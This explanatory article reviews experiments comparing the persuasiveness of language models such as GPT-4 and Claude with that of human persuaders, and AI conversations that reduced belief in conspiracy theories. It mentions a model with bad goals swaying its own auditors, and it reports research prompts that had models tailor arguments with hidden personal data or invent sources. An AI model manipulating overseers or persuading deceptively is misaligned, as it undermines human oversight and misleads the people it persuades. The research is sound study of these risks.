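# How persuasive frontier AI models are compared with human persuaders

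## How persuasion is measured and compared

Persuasion is the deliberate attempt to change what other people believe, prefer or do by communicating with them. Political campaigns, charities, advertisers and health agencies spend heavily on it, and social scientists have studied it in experiments for decades. In the early 2020s, researchers began testing large language models as persuaders too. Developers train these computer programs on enormous quantities of text to predict how a passage continues, then train them further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models, and "frontier" models are the most capable ones at any given date. Researchers have since compared these models with human persuaders, on the same issues and with similar audiences, to see which change opinions more.

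An early worry was that AI could produce propaganda cheaply. To test this, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, showed US adults articles from covert Iranian and Russian campaigns and articles on the same topics written by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Concern grew with models that can hold conversations. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, point out that political campaigns reportedly already use AI to text with voters, that hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots each week, and that a model with badly chosen goals might sway the people whose job is to audit it. They also see possible benefits, such as cheap advocacy for small charities that cannot afford professionals.

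### The standard experiment

Most of the experiments share one design, and the 2026 experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues are a good example. The persuader tries to change a view, and the persuadee is the person whose view the researchers measure. Persuadees came from Prolific, an online marketplace for paid study participants. Each one first rated a policy statement on three 0–100 agreement items, which the researchers averaged. Software then assigned the persuadee at random, on arrival, to a model instructed to argue for the statement, a human with the same task, or a control. The two typed to each other in strict turns, for two to ten turns, and nobody told the persuadee whether the partner was human. A typical conversation lasted six turns and 14 minutes. Afterwards the persuadee rated the statement again.

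These comparisons rely mainly on random assignment. With about a thousand people in each group, it makes the groups nearly alike in age, politics, stubbornness and any traits nobody asked about. A difference that appears afterwards comes from the conversations or from chance.

The control group also talked to a model, but about a neutral, non-political topic. This active control lets the researchers subtract the effects of having a long chat and answering the same question twice. The persuasive effect is the average opinion after the conversation among people who talked with a persuader, minus the average in the control group.

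Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 Americans debate either each other or GPT-4, and used the debates between humans as the baseline. In most conditions, the debates moved people's opinions further towards the side they had been assigned to argue. Any lead over the human debaters in that study is therefore measured against people who, on average, made their opponents agree with them less.

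Researchers usually preregister a study before recruiting anyone, by filing a dated public plan that states the hypotheses, sample and analysis. This makes it hard to run many analyses and publish only the most favorable one. Researchers may still change the plan if they disclose the change. Salvi and colleagues registered nine conditions but ran twelve, and also published the nine-condition analysis.

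### One set of data, several measures

The most common measure of persuasion is the shift in people's ratings on a 0–100 scale, in percentage points (pp). To see how it relates to other measures, suppose 3,000 people rate the statement "The city should charge drivers to enter the centre". Then 1,000 chat about gardening, 1,000 talk to a human persuader and 1,000 talk to an AI model.

| Group | Average rating afterwards | Persuasive effect | People above 50 | Odds of being above 50 |
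|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 50 | – | 400 | 0.67 |
| Human persuader | 54 | 4 pp | 480 | 0.92 |
| Model | 56 | 6 pp | 520 | 1.08 |

The results in this table can be correctly reported in several ways. The model moved opinion 2 points further than the humans did on a 100-point scale. It was also 50% more persuasive, since it moved opinion 6 points and the humans moved it 4. A third measure is the odds of support, which are the number of people who support the statement divided by the number who do not. The odds were 62.5% higher among people who talked to the model than in the control group (1.083 divided by 0.667 is 1.625), but only 17% higher than among people who talked to the human persuaders. A reader who sees only one of these figures cannot work out the others without the table.

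The same result can look larger or smaller depending on the measure used. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) state in the abstract of *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* that better prompting raised persuasiveness by as much as 27%, which was a rise from 8.34 to 10.60 points. In the propaganda experiment by Goldstein and colleagues, 24.4% of respondents agreed with a claim without reading anything about it, and 47.4% agreed after reading the original article. That is a rise of 23 percentage points, a near doubling, or a 2.8-fold increase in the odds. The experiment tested static messages, which people read without any back-and-forth, so its figures also measure something different from the effect of a 15-minute conversation.

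Salvi and colleagues used the odds ratio because their persuadees answered on a scale from 1 to 5, where the step from "disagree" to "neutral" need not be as large as the step from "agree" to "strongly agree". They measured the odds that a persuadee's answer after the debate was above any given point on that scale. Some debaters received personal facts about their opponent, such as age and political affiliation, so that they could tailor their arguments, which is called personalization. GPT-4 with these facts raised the odds of agreement by 81.2% compared with a human debater without them. This means that when the two were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time (1.812 divided by 2.812). A plainer regression on the same debates, which the researchers considered less suited to the data, gave an increase of 0.36 of a point on the five-point scale.

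Compliance rate is how often people do what a persuader wants. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) measured it with a quiz that had two possible answers to each question. Persuaders argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong one half the time. Participants followed the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 67.5% of cases and human persuaders in 59.9%. Someone who ignored the persuader would still comply about half the time by chance, so the model's influence was about 17.5 percentage points and the humans' about 10.

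A later experiment used r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where posters invite others to argue them out of an opinion. It measured the share of comments that earned a delta, the mark a poster gives to a comment that changed their view. Posters did not rate their opinions beforehand, there was no control group, and a poster whose view shifts only a little may not award a delta.

These measures can't be converted into one another. A delta is a yes-or-no judgment that someone volunteers, a compliance rate concerns a choice with a right answer, and a shift in points is an average that can combine people who moved a lot with people who did not move. In the invented example, the model's 6 points could come from everyone moving 6 points or from 120 people moving 50 and the rest not moving. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025)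 found five-point, 101-point and yes-or-no scales among only seven comparable studies, and judged that the results could rarely be compared as published.

Their partial remedy was a standardized effect size called Hedges' g. It is the difference between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual answers spread), with a small correction for small samples. If ratings in the example have a standard deviation of 25, the model's 2-point lead becomes a g of 0.08. This puts all results in one unit, but the size of that unit depends on what counts as an individual answer. In Liu and colleagues' quiz, each person's compliance rate is an average over ten questions. Those averages have a standard deviation of about 20 points, so the 7.6-point lead gives a g of roughly 0.38. Single yes-or-no answers have a standard deviation of about 48 points, so the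 same lead gives a g of about 0.16.

### Confidence intervals

Each of these numbers would differ slightly if the researchers repeated the experiment. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated from the data by a method that, over many repetitions, captures the true value 95% of the time. If the interval for a difference excludes zero, researchers call the difference statistically significant. The interval for the 7.6-point lead in the quiz runs from 4.7 to 10.6, which leaves little doubt that a lead existed.

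The GPT-4 experiment was smaller, with 50 debates in each of its twelve conditions, so its intervals are wide. The 81.2% advantage for GPT-4 with the personal facts has a range from 26.0% to 160.7%, so it is probably real but its size is very uncertain. Without those facts, GPT-4's odds were 21.9% higher than the human debaters', with a range that includes zero. Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 gives odds about 49% higher with the personal facts than without them. The original article called that difference significant, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew the claim in *Author Correction* after they found a calculation error, and gave a range from −2.9% to +127.6%. The experiment was too small to show whether personalization helped.

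### The ladder of human comparators

A claim that a model is more persuasive than humans depends on which humans the researchers chose for comparison, known as the human comparator. Comparators can be roughly ranked from weaker to stronger.

The lowest tier of human persuader is the crowd worker, recruited from an online marketplace for a flat fee. The human debaters who faced GPT-4 belong here. They earned €2.50, argued a side that the researchers had drawn at random, and had three or four minutes for each stage. The next tier is the crowd worker with money at stake. Liu and colleagues warn that unmotivated human participants may make a model look better than it is, so they paid their persuaders whenever a quiz taker chose the answer the persuader was arguing for.

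Selected crowd workers are a stronger comparison group still. For their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues ran a four-round elimination tournament in which 1,154 Prolific workers tried to persuade strangers, and invited roughly the top tenth to compete against the models. They offered a first prize of £1,000 and a bonus for each conversation that grew with the worker's effect relative to the AI's. Experts, people with a record of persuading, are the strongest group. The same team recruited 56 competitive debaters, each of whom had reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and 19 professional canvassers who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations. The debaters also chose the issues and had about eight paid hours to research them.

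We can now compare the invented model, with its 6-point effect, against progressively stronger human persuaders. The human persuaders in the earlier table were selected crowd workers. The other effects are also invented.

| Human comparator | Human effect | Model's lead | "More persuasive" by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd worker, flat fee | 2 pp | 4 pp | 200% |
| Crowd worker paid for success | 3 pp | 3 pp | 100% |
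| Selected crowd worker | 4 pp | 2 pp | 50% |
| Expert | 5 pp | 1 pp | 20% |

The model's effect is the same in every row. As the comparator improves, the model's lead in points shrinks to a quarter and its relative lead shrinks to a tenth. The relative lead shrinks more because a weak comparator both widens the gap and gives a smaller number to divide by. Against a comparator with an effect of half a point, the model would be "twelve times as persuasive". The meaning of "superhuman" also depends on the comparator, since it can mean better than an average person or better than the best persuader.

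Experts can also perform worse in a study than their records suggest. The debaters and canvassers had to type to strangers on a platform that disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-generated text. Hackenburg and colleagues concede that the ban on pasting may have slowed them compared with settings where they could paste prepared answers, and that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might have done better.

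### Threats to validity

Even a well-run comparison can mislead because persuadees often guess what the researcher wants. Someone who rates a statement, hears fifteen minutes of argument for it and then rates it again can see the purpose of the study and may change their rating to oblige the researcher. Subtracting the control group's change does not remove this bias, because a control chat about gardening gives no such hint. The bias affects comparisons between a model and a human less, because both groups get the same hint, but only if persuadees treat the two partners alike, which they may not. In the GPT-4 debates, people recognized the AI about three times in four, and those who believed they faced an AI agreed with it more. Salvi and colleagues could not tell whether people find it easier to concede to a machine or whether good arguments made them suspect one. Paying persuadees for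 correct answers, as Liu and colleagues did with their quiz takers, helps reduce the bias because going along with a bad argument then costs them money. Measuring opinions again months later also helps, since few people would still be obliging a researcher by then.

Unequal drop-out is harder to see. Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, but they may no longer be comparable if irritated persuadees quit one group more often than another. Suppose that 980 of 1,000 people finish with the invented model and 940 of 1,000 with the human persuaders. A standard check, known as Lee bounds, removes the surplus of 40 from the model's group in the least favourable way, by deleting its 40 highest ratings. If all 40 were 100, the model's average falls from 56 to 54.1 and its lead shrinks from 2 points to about 0.1. In the 2026 experiments, between 3.5% and 5.0% of persuadees dropped out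 after meeting their partner, and in two of the four studies the rate was lower among those who talked to the AI. The AI's lead stayed above zero after this trimming. For the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues replaced each missing second rating with the person's first one, which assumes that the conversation had no effect on those who left, and their main results held.

Participants in nearly all of this research are paid for their attention. Every study that Hölbling and colleagues pooled recruited from paid online panels, whereas people outside a study can stop reading whenever they like. Money may not be the only reason participants stay, since persuadees in the 2025 experiments could collect their fixed fee after two turns but stayed for seven on average. However, they had already signed up for a survey, and both Hackenburg teams doubt that people would sit through such conversations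 in ordinary life. If attention fell equally for every persuader, all the effects would shrink and the ranking might stay the same. But attention could fall more for persuaders who write more. In the quiz, Claude wrote about 70 words per question and the human persuaders about 14, and an unpaid reader may be less willing to finish the longer text.

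## From written messages to live debates with GPT-4, 2023–2024

In 2023 and early 2024, researchers who compared AI with human persuaders mostly found that the two did about equally well. Huang and Wang (2023), in *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?*, pooled 121 randomized experiments with 53,977 participants and found no overall difference. AI was less effective at changing people's stated intentions, but about as effective at changing their attitudes and behavior. However, according to CityU, the Hong Kong university where Huang works, the "AI" in these experiments included smart speakers, robot journalists, recommendation systems and AI doctors as well as chatbots. An average over such different systems gives little idea of how well a language model can argue a case.

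### Written messages

*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments from November and December 2022, whose results first circulated in 2023. In one, GPT-3 wrote 50 messages of about 200 words in favor of banning smoking in public places, and crowd workers wrote another 50 from the same instructions. The researchers promised $100 to the worker whose message persuaded readers most, and only accepted writers who already leaned towards the ban, so nobody had to argue against their own opinion.

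About 1,200 Americans then rated the ban on a 0–100 scale before and after reading a text. One group read a model's message, one read a human's, and one read a model's message that a person had picked as the best of five. A control group read about something irrelevant, such as the history of skiing. Another experiment, with about 2,000 people, had the same four groups but concerned a ban on assault weapons. The table gives the persuasive effects in points on the 0–100 scale.

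| Policy | Model's message | Human's message | Model's message picked by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking ban | 3.62 | 3.36 | 5.04 |
| Assault weapons ban | 1.81 | 2.35 | 2.35 |

The model was 0.26 points ahead of humans on smoking and 0.52 points behind on weapons, and neither difference was statistically significant. This doesn't prove that the two were equal, because the estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the smoking messages runs from 1.60 points in the humans' favor to 2.12 points in the model's favor, which is wide when the effects themselves are about 3.5 points. Bai and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. These favored "no difference" by more than 20 to 1 in both experiments, so rough equality is the best reading. In a third experiment, which had no human messages, the models' texts moved support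 for four other policies, including a carbon tax and paid parental leave, by an average of 3.15 points.

About 94% of people who read an unselected model message on assault weapons thought a person had written it, almost the same share as among those who read a human's message. But readers rated whoever wrote the model's messages as better informed, more logical and less angry, and the human authors as more inclined to tell stories.

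The crowd workers in these experiments were amateurs, whereas Goldstein and colleagues used a tougher comparator, real propaganda. After reading a GPT-3 article, 43.5% of respondents agreed with its main claim, compared with 47.4% after reading the original propaganda. The gap was no longer significant once a person had removed the two of 18 GPT-3 articles that failed to make the intended point. With better-written prompts and only the best of three articles on each topic, agreement rose to 52.7%, above the original propaganda. Luck probably inflates that figure, because the researchers identified the best articles from the same respondents' answers.

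Anthropic ran a similar test on its own Claude models and published it in April 2024 as *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*. Its researchers chose 28 topics on which few people have firm opinions, such as ethical guidelines for space exploration, and wrote a supporting and an opposing claim for each. Three people wrote about 250 words in defense of each of the 56 claims, with a bonus for the most persuasive author. Five Claude models wrote arguments of the same length from four prompts, one of which allowed them to make up facts and sources. Readers rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read one argument for it, and rated it again. The study had 3,832 participants, and three of them judged each argument.

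The human arguments scored highest, but their lead over Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's most capable model, was not statistically significant. Newer models did better than older ones of the same class. The prompt that allowed models to make things up worked best overall, which suggests that readers seldom checked what they read. Most readers changed their ratings by one point or not at all.

Anthropic's averages are hard to interpret for two reasons. First, they combine each model's scores on all four prompts, whereas anyone trying to persuade people would use the most effective one, so they understate how persuasive the models can be. Second, the control condition was weak. Claude 2 argued against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and readers' ratings barely changed. But someone who won't pretend to doubt such a fact may still adjust a rating about space exploration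 to please the researchers.

Researchers disagreed about whether better models would keep becoming more persuasive. Anthropic found that persuasiveness rose steadily from one model generation to the next. *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* (2024) reports an experiment from April and May 2024 in which 25,982 US adults read static messages on ten policy issues. The researchers concluded instead that making models larger would soon stop making such messages more persuasive. In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, an experiment with 4,955 people, GPT-4's messages on polarized US issues rivaled those of human persuasion experts and beat them on some issues.

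### A debate with a stranger

In all these experiments, people read a text on their own. A persuader in a conversation can also respond to objections, and companies train their chatbots for conversation. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), a preprint from March 2024, reported the first results of a live test. It covered 820 participants, and the article in *Nature Human Behaviour* the following year covered 900. The extra 80 all took part in debates between two humans in which one saw personal facts about the other. The preprint's headline figure of 81.7% and the article's 81.2% therefore come from essentially the same debates, and the second is not an independent replication of the first.

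The researchers varied three things in a 2 × 2 × 3 design. The opponent was either another participant or GPT-4, in a version OpenAI released in June 2023. The opponent either did or did not see personal facts about the persuadee. The topic came from one of three sets, grouped by how strongly people felt about them. Each of the twelve conditions had 50 debates.

Participants first filled in a short survey, which supplied the personal facts: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Every five minutes, software matched everyone who had finished it with an opponent, a topic and a side to argue. The rest followed a simplified version of competitive debating:

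1. In one minute, before learning their side, participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 and said how much they had thought about it before.
2. Both sides had four minutes to write an opening argument.
3. Both sides had three minutes to answer the other's opening.
4. Both sides had three minutes for a conclusion.
5. Participants rated the proposition again and guessed whether their opponent was a human or an AI. The researchers then told them the truth.

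When GPT-4 received the personal facts, its prompt included instructions to use them to make its arguments more convincing, but never to mention them or reveal that it had them. The prompt marked political orientation as important. Human debaters who received the same facts had to read them and work them into an argument within the usual time limits.

The topics were familiar public questions, sorted into three sets by strength of opinion. The researchers had 20 crowd workers rate each of 60 candidate topics, dropped the ten with the most one-sided answers and the twenty that seemed hardest to debate, and sorted the other 30 by the average distance of people's answers from neutral. The set with the weakest opinions included whether abortion and the death penalty should be legal, and the set with the strongest included whether students should wear uniforms. Salvi and colleagues acknowledged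 in the preprint that the sets corresponded very poorly to how strongly the debaters themselves felt.

### What the 81.2% and the 64.4% mean

The outcome was how much the persuadee agreed with the opponent's side after the debate. For example, someone assigned to defend school uniforms who rated them 4 out of 5 before the debate and 3 afterwards moved one point towards the opponent. The statistical model adjusted for each person's initial rating and estimated how much each type of opponent multiplied the odds of higher final agreement with the opponent's side. It assumed that this effect was the same at every point on the scale.

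Salvi and colleagues compared every other group with people who had debated a human without personal facts:

| Opponent | Personal facts | Odds of agreeing more with the opponent | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | No | baseline | – |
| Human | Yes | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |
| GPT-4 | No | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| GPT-4 | Yes | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |

To illustrate an 81.2% rise in the odds, suppose that 40 of 100 people who debate a human finish with a rating of 3 or more for the opponent's side. The odds are 40 to 60, or 0.67. Multiplying them by 1.812 gives 1.21, which means about 55 in 100 people who debate GPT-4 would finish with such a rating, 15 more than with a human opponent. That is a large difference, but far less than the near doubling that "81%" may suggest.

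The 64.4% is the same odds ratio expressed as a probability, where 50% means no difference. Its confidence interval runs from roughly 56% to 72%. It excludes ties between GPT-4 and the human, which are common on a five-point scale. If 40 of 100 comparisons were ties, GPT-4 would come out ahead in about 39 and the human in about 21.

Journalists and press officers often got this wrong. Scimex's press summary, *Could ChatGPT be more persuasive than people?*, described GPT-4 as "64.4% more persuasive than human opponents". This would mean that GPT-4 moved opinion 1.644 times as far as the humans did, but no such ratio exists because the human debaters moved opinion the wrong way. According to the preprint, people who debated a human without personal facts about them ended up 0.22 points further from their opponent's side on average, while those who debated GPT-4 with such facts ended up 0.14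 points closer to it. The gap is 0.36 points on a scale from 1 to 5.

eWeek's headline, *'Fascinating and Terrifying': AI Wins 64% of Online Arguments Compared to Humans*, is wrong for different reasons, since nobody judged who won the debates and the 64% excludes ties. The title of Dolan (2025), *Scientists demonstrate that "AI's superhuman persuasiveness is already a reality"*, claims more than the study's design could show, because the human debaters were crowd workers.

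People who debated humans probably moved away from their opponent's side partly because of the format. Participants spent four minutes writing arguments for their own side before they read any from the other, and Salvi and colleagues suspect that many of them partly convinced themselves. People who debated GPT-4 without personal facts also moved slightly away from its side on average. The experiment shows that GPT-4 with personal facts did better than human debaters, but it had no control group that skipped the debate or discussed something neutral, so it can't give a persuasive effect to compare with the 2 to 4 points that Bai and colleagues measured.

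### With and without the personal facts

Without personal facts, GPT-4 was not significantly better than the human debaters. This does not establish that they were equally persuasive, because the interval in the table includes both a modest disadvantage and a very large lead for GPT-4. The result is consistent with the earlier results for static messages.

Human debaters had a lower estimated effect with the personal facts than without them, although this could easily be chance. Salvi and colleagues point out that these debaters had no extra time to take in the information. In a September 2026 correction, they withdrew the claim that personal facts significantly improved GPT-4's persuasiveness, but they still write that GPT-4 used the facts more effectively than humans did. The evidence for this is thin, because the confidence intervals for GPT-4's apparent gain and the humans' apparent loss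 both include zero.

Earlier experiments on personalization had also disagreed. The preprint by Salvi and colleagues recounts that Hackenburg and Margetts found no significant benefit from giving GPT-4 people's demographic and political details. Matz and colleagues found that ChatGPT's messages worked better when it tailored them to readers' psychological profiles, and Simchon and colleagues found a slight benefit from matching political ads to personality. In 2025, much larger experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalization added little. Together with the correction, this makes it likely that most of GPT-4's lead came from its general ability to argue, and that the small groups made the benefit of the personal facts look larger than it was.

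GPT-4's style was also much the same with and without the facts about its opponent, and Salvi and colleagues suggested that the facts instead affected which arguments it chose. GPT-4 differed much more clearly from the human debaters. It relied on logic and factual knowledge, while humans used "I" and "you" more, told more stories, appealed to what they had in common with their opponent, and expressed more support and trust. Their texts were also longer and easier to read. The prompt caused some of these differences, because it limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences per stage and told it not to address its opponent directly unless the opponent did so first.

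### How much the debates can show

The human debaters had no particular skill in persuasion and little reason to try hard, since each earned the same fee whether or not the opponent's opinion changed. In the 2025 quiz experiment with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, human persuaders were paid for success. The researchers in the GPT-4 study also discarded 20 debates in which a human had clearly used an AI model or copied text. If they missed any, the human side would look more like GPT-4 than it should.

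Assigning sides at random might have handicapped humans more than GPT-4, since people may argue badly for views they don't hold. To check this, Salvi and colleagues repeated the analysis using only opponents who had argued for a side they already agreed with. GPT-4 with personal facts still raised the odds of agreement by 122.8%, with an interval of 6.2% to 367.3%. This result doesn't suggest that insincere arguments explain GPT-4's lead, but the sample was too small to rule that out.

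Persuadees agreed more with opponents they believed were AI, and they recognized GPT-4 far more reliably than they recognized humans, whom they identified only 52% of the time. These beliefs do not seem to account for GPT-4's lead. Adjusting for them reduced the lead of GPT-4 with personal facts only from 81.2% to 70.2%, though this isn't conclusive because people reported their beliefs only after the debate.

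The effect of firm opinions is also unclear. On strong-opinion topics, GPT-4 with personal facts raised the odds by 64.2%, with an interval from −14.7% to +216.1%. This might mean that firm opinions are harder to move, but each set contained only a third of the debates, and the sorting of topics was unreliable. A more useful result from the preprint is that participants were much less likely to change their rating, in either direction, on topics that the crowd workers who rated them had said they knew well.

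The debates also differed from most arguments online. They lasted about ten minutes, followed fixed stages and took place between strangers who didn't know each other's names or reputations. The people being persuaded had a side to defend, whereas someone reading a social media thread often has none. A commentator for Science Media Centre Spain noted that a chatbot normally gathers information about its user itself, and said researchers should test this situation and other companies' models. The experiment gave GPT-4 a ready-made profile, which is simpler and more limited than what someone reveals over months of conversation.

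Participants gave their second rating soon after the debate, and the researchers did not contact them again, so a shift of a third of a point might have disappeared by the next day. Anthropic's static-message experiment also had no later follow-up, and its researchers acknowledged that they didn't know whether anyone's actions had changed.

Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues later observed in *This House Debates AI* that most evidence on AI persuasion came from single messages, weak human comparators or both. The GPT-4 debates went beyond single messages but still used weak human comparators. Salvi and colleagues recommended that future studies include people experienced in competitive debating, political campaigns or public communication.

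## Conversations that reduced belief in conspiracy theories, 2024–2026

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, published in *Science* in September 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked people who believed in a conspiracy theory to discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of OpenAI's model. Unlike the GPT-4 debates, the study had a control group and a follow-up with some participants two months later. But it had no human persuaders, which the debates did include, so it can show how far the model moved people and for how long, but not whether the model did better than a person would have.

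### Why psychologists expected evidence to fail

Conspiracy theories explain events as the secret work of powerful people with bad intentions, and psychologists often cite them as beliefs that evidence cannot shift. A popular explanation is that the theories meet psychological needs such as control, certainty, security or feeling unique. They can also be part of belonging to a group. People who believe for these reasons may ignore or explain away contrary facts, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. If so, arguing with them is very unlikely to change their minds unless their needs change first.

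Past results fitted this view. Costello and colleagues found little evidence that anyone had talked existing believers out of a conspiracy theory. Researchers had more often tried easier tasks, such as presenting arguments for a theory and then rebutting them, and even in those the average effect was small (Hedges' g = 0.16 across 273 results).

Costello and colleagues suspected that earlier counterarguments had been too general. Committed believers often know more about their theory than the skeptics who argue with them, and two people can believe the same theory for quite different reasons. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues later studied 112 people who defended the "Great Replacement" theory, which alleges a plot to replace white Christians. They found that 60% of the supporting claims were each made by only one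 person. A leaflet could not answer all of those claims, but a language model can reply to the ones each person raises.

### How the conversations worked

In the first experiment, in January 2024, American participants described a conspiracy theory they found credible and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo condensed the theory into one sentence, which participants rated from 0 (definitely false) through 50 (uncertain) to 100 (definitely true). To cover only believers, the analysis excluded people who had named no conspiracy theory or whose rating was below 50.

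Software then randomly assigned 60% of participants to discuss their theory with the model and 40% to a control group. The researchers gave the model each person's theory, reasons and rating, and instructed it to change the person's mind. Each conversation had three rounds and lasted 8.4 minutes on average, and the model's replies often ran to hundreds of words. The control group talked to the same model about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether cats are better than dogs. All participants knew they were talking to an AI. Afterwards they rated the sentence about their theory again.

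A second, larger experiment repeated this with small changes. The researchers no longer asked participants to rate 15 well-known conspiracy theories before naming their own, because the list might have influenced their answers. They also disabled copying and pasting to stop participants from using a chatbot to write their answers. The two experiments included 2,190 believers, according to the original article.

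### How far belief fell

After the conversations in the first experiment, belief was 16.8 points lower than in the control group (95% confidence interval 13.8 to 19.7). In the second, it was 12.3 points lower (10.1 to 14.7). The article's abstract describes the effect as a fall of about 20%, which is a percentage of people's starting rating, not the share of people who stopped believing. Someone who began at 80 would end at 64, still leaning towards the theory. In the first experiment, 27.4% of those who discussed their theory ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group, so the conversation turned about 25 in every 100 believers into doubters.

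These effects are several times larger than the 2 to 5 points that Bai and colleagues found for written messages about smoking and assault weapons, but that doesn't prove conversation is that much more persuasive. The analysis included only people who already believed a theory, so their belief had a lot of room to fall. They were also judging a factual claim instead of a policy, and had chosen a subject that interested them.

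The effect was smaller for people who said their theory was extremely important to their view of the world. Their belief fell by 5.8 points relative to the control group, with an interval of 0.3 to 11.4. Belief fell by 10.6 points for theories about fraud in the 2020 US presidential election and by 11.8 points for theories about COVID-19. People with more trust in AI and public institutions changed their minds more.

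The researchers contacted participants in the first experiment again after ten days and after two months, and found no significant change in belief since the end of the conversation. The estimated change at two months was 0.03 points, with an interval from −2.24 to 2.31. About 14% of participants did not complete the follow-up, but the effect would still be 12.7 points if all of them had returned to their original rating. An effect that lasts this long is unlikely to come from a wish to please the researchers.

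The conversations also reduced belief in theories that were not discussed. In the first experiment, average belief in 15 well-known theories, excluding the one a participant had discussed, dropped by 3.1 points among participants who talked about their own theory and rose by 1.6 points in the control group. For theories that participants had believed beforehand, belief dropped by 9.4 points after these conversations and by 3.3 points in the control group. Part of the general drop remained two months later. In the second experiment, participants became more willing to unfollow accounts that promote their theory, and to ignore or argue with people who believe it. Their intention to join a protest supporting the theory did not change significantly, but few had intended to do so anyway. The researchers did not measure actual behavior.

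### Whether the model told the truth

A model could win such arguments with invented facts, so Costello and colleagues hired a professional fact-checker to assess all 128 claims that GPT-4 Turbo made in a set of example conversations covering the 11 main types of theory. The fact-checker rated 127 of them (99.2%) as true, one as misleading and none as false, and found no political bias. This is reassuring, but the 128 claims are a tiny share of what the model wrote in more than a thousand conversations.

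Only 1.2% of participants named a theory that is true, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret program of mind-control experiments. Their belief did not fall significantly, and the change differed significantly from the fall in belief among participants who named false theories. But the group was so small that the confidence interval for its change runs from a 39-point drop to a 52-point rise, so the result is only weak evidence that the model's persuasiveness depends on its arguments being correct.

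### A correction and two replications

In 2026, *Science* published an editorial expression of concern, a notice that warns readers of possible problems while a journal investigates. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* reports that problems with the public dataset had made some of the published values difficult to reproduce. The researchers investigated and found that their analysis had not applied the screening rules as the article described them, and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data.

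On 29 September 2026, Costello, Pennycook and Rand posted corrected files in their public archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. The corrected samples contain 748 people in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second, 96 fewer in total than the article reported. Across the two corrected samples, 2,044 people rated their belief before and after the conversation. The estimated reduction in belief is still about 20%, and the researchers still report that it lasted two months. The original article's more detailed figures, such as the 16.8 and 12.3 points, predate this correction and may differ slightly from the corrected values.

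Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, told Retraction Watch (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*) that he and his students had reproduced the paper's results in two experiments of their own. Independent replication is better evidence than a reanalysis by the original team because errors in the original data don't carry over to a new sample.

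### The people who still believed

In the first experiment, nearly three-quarters of those who discussed their theory still rated their belief in it at or above the midpoint of the scale afterwards. Critics, including the psychologist Robbie Sutton, have objected that most participants therefore remained believers, and that the conversations did not address the needs behind their beliefs.

Costello and colleagues considered whether conspiracy beliefs persist mainly because they satisfy psychological needs. If so, the model's arguments should have failed, because it mainly offered facts and alternative explanations and did not try to satisfy those needs. The researchers concede that needs may still play some role, particularly in how people first come to believe a theory. The two-month follow-up supports their argument, because unmet needs might have been expected to restore the old belief,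 but two months is a short time for a belief someone may have held for decades.

Most participants became less sure of the conspiracy theory they believed, but only a minority came to reject it, which limits the study's conclusions. The researchers also think it unlikely that many entrenched believers would choose to talk to a chatbot designed to change their minds.

### Whether it matters that the persuader is an AI

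As in the GPT-4 debates, participants in the 2024 study may have been persuaded more easily because they believed their opponent was a machine. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the effect depends on this. Their preprint, *AI reduces conspiracy beliefs even when presented as a human expert*, describes a preregistered experiment with 955 participants, who named either a conspiracy theory or another poorly founded belief. The conversations reduced belief even when participants thought they were talking to a human expert.

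In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, a separate Dutch and German team (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) concluded that chatbots work despite people's awareness that they are AI, rather than because of it. Both studies suggest that most of the effect came from the arguments.

Neither result shows how well a human would do, because the model still supplied the arguments and only the apparent messenger changed. A fair human comparison would also be hard to set up. Participants could name any theory they liked and the model answered within moments, whereas the expert debaters in the 2026 experiments could prepare their issues in advance. A person with no time to prepare would probably do worse than the model on an unfamiliar theory, while a specialist on that theory might do as well or better. These studies tested neither case.

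### What happens without the facts

If the arguments matter, a conversation without facts should have much less effect. *Just the facts*, a preprint that followed the *Science* article, reports an experiment in which 1,297 people each had one of eight versions of the conversation with GPT-4, each with some feature changed. Belief fell in most versions. According to Rabb and colleagues, several of whom worked on that project, it concluded that the effect comes mainly from the factual content of the model's replies.

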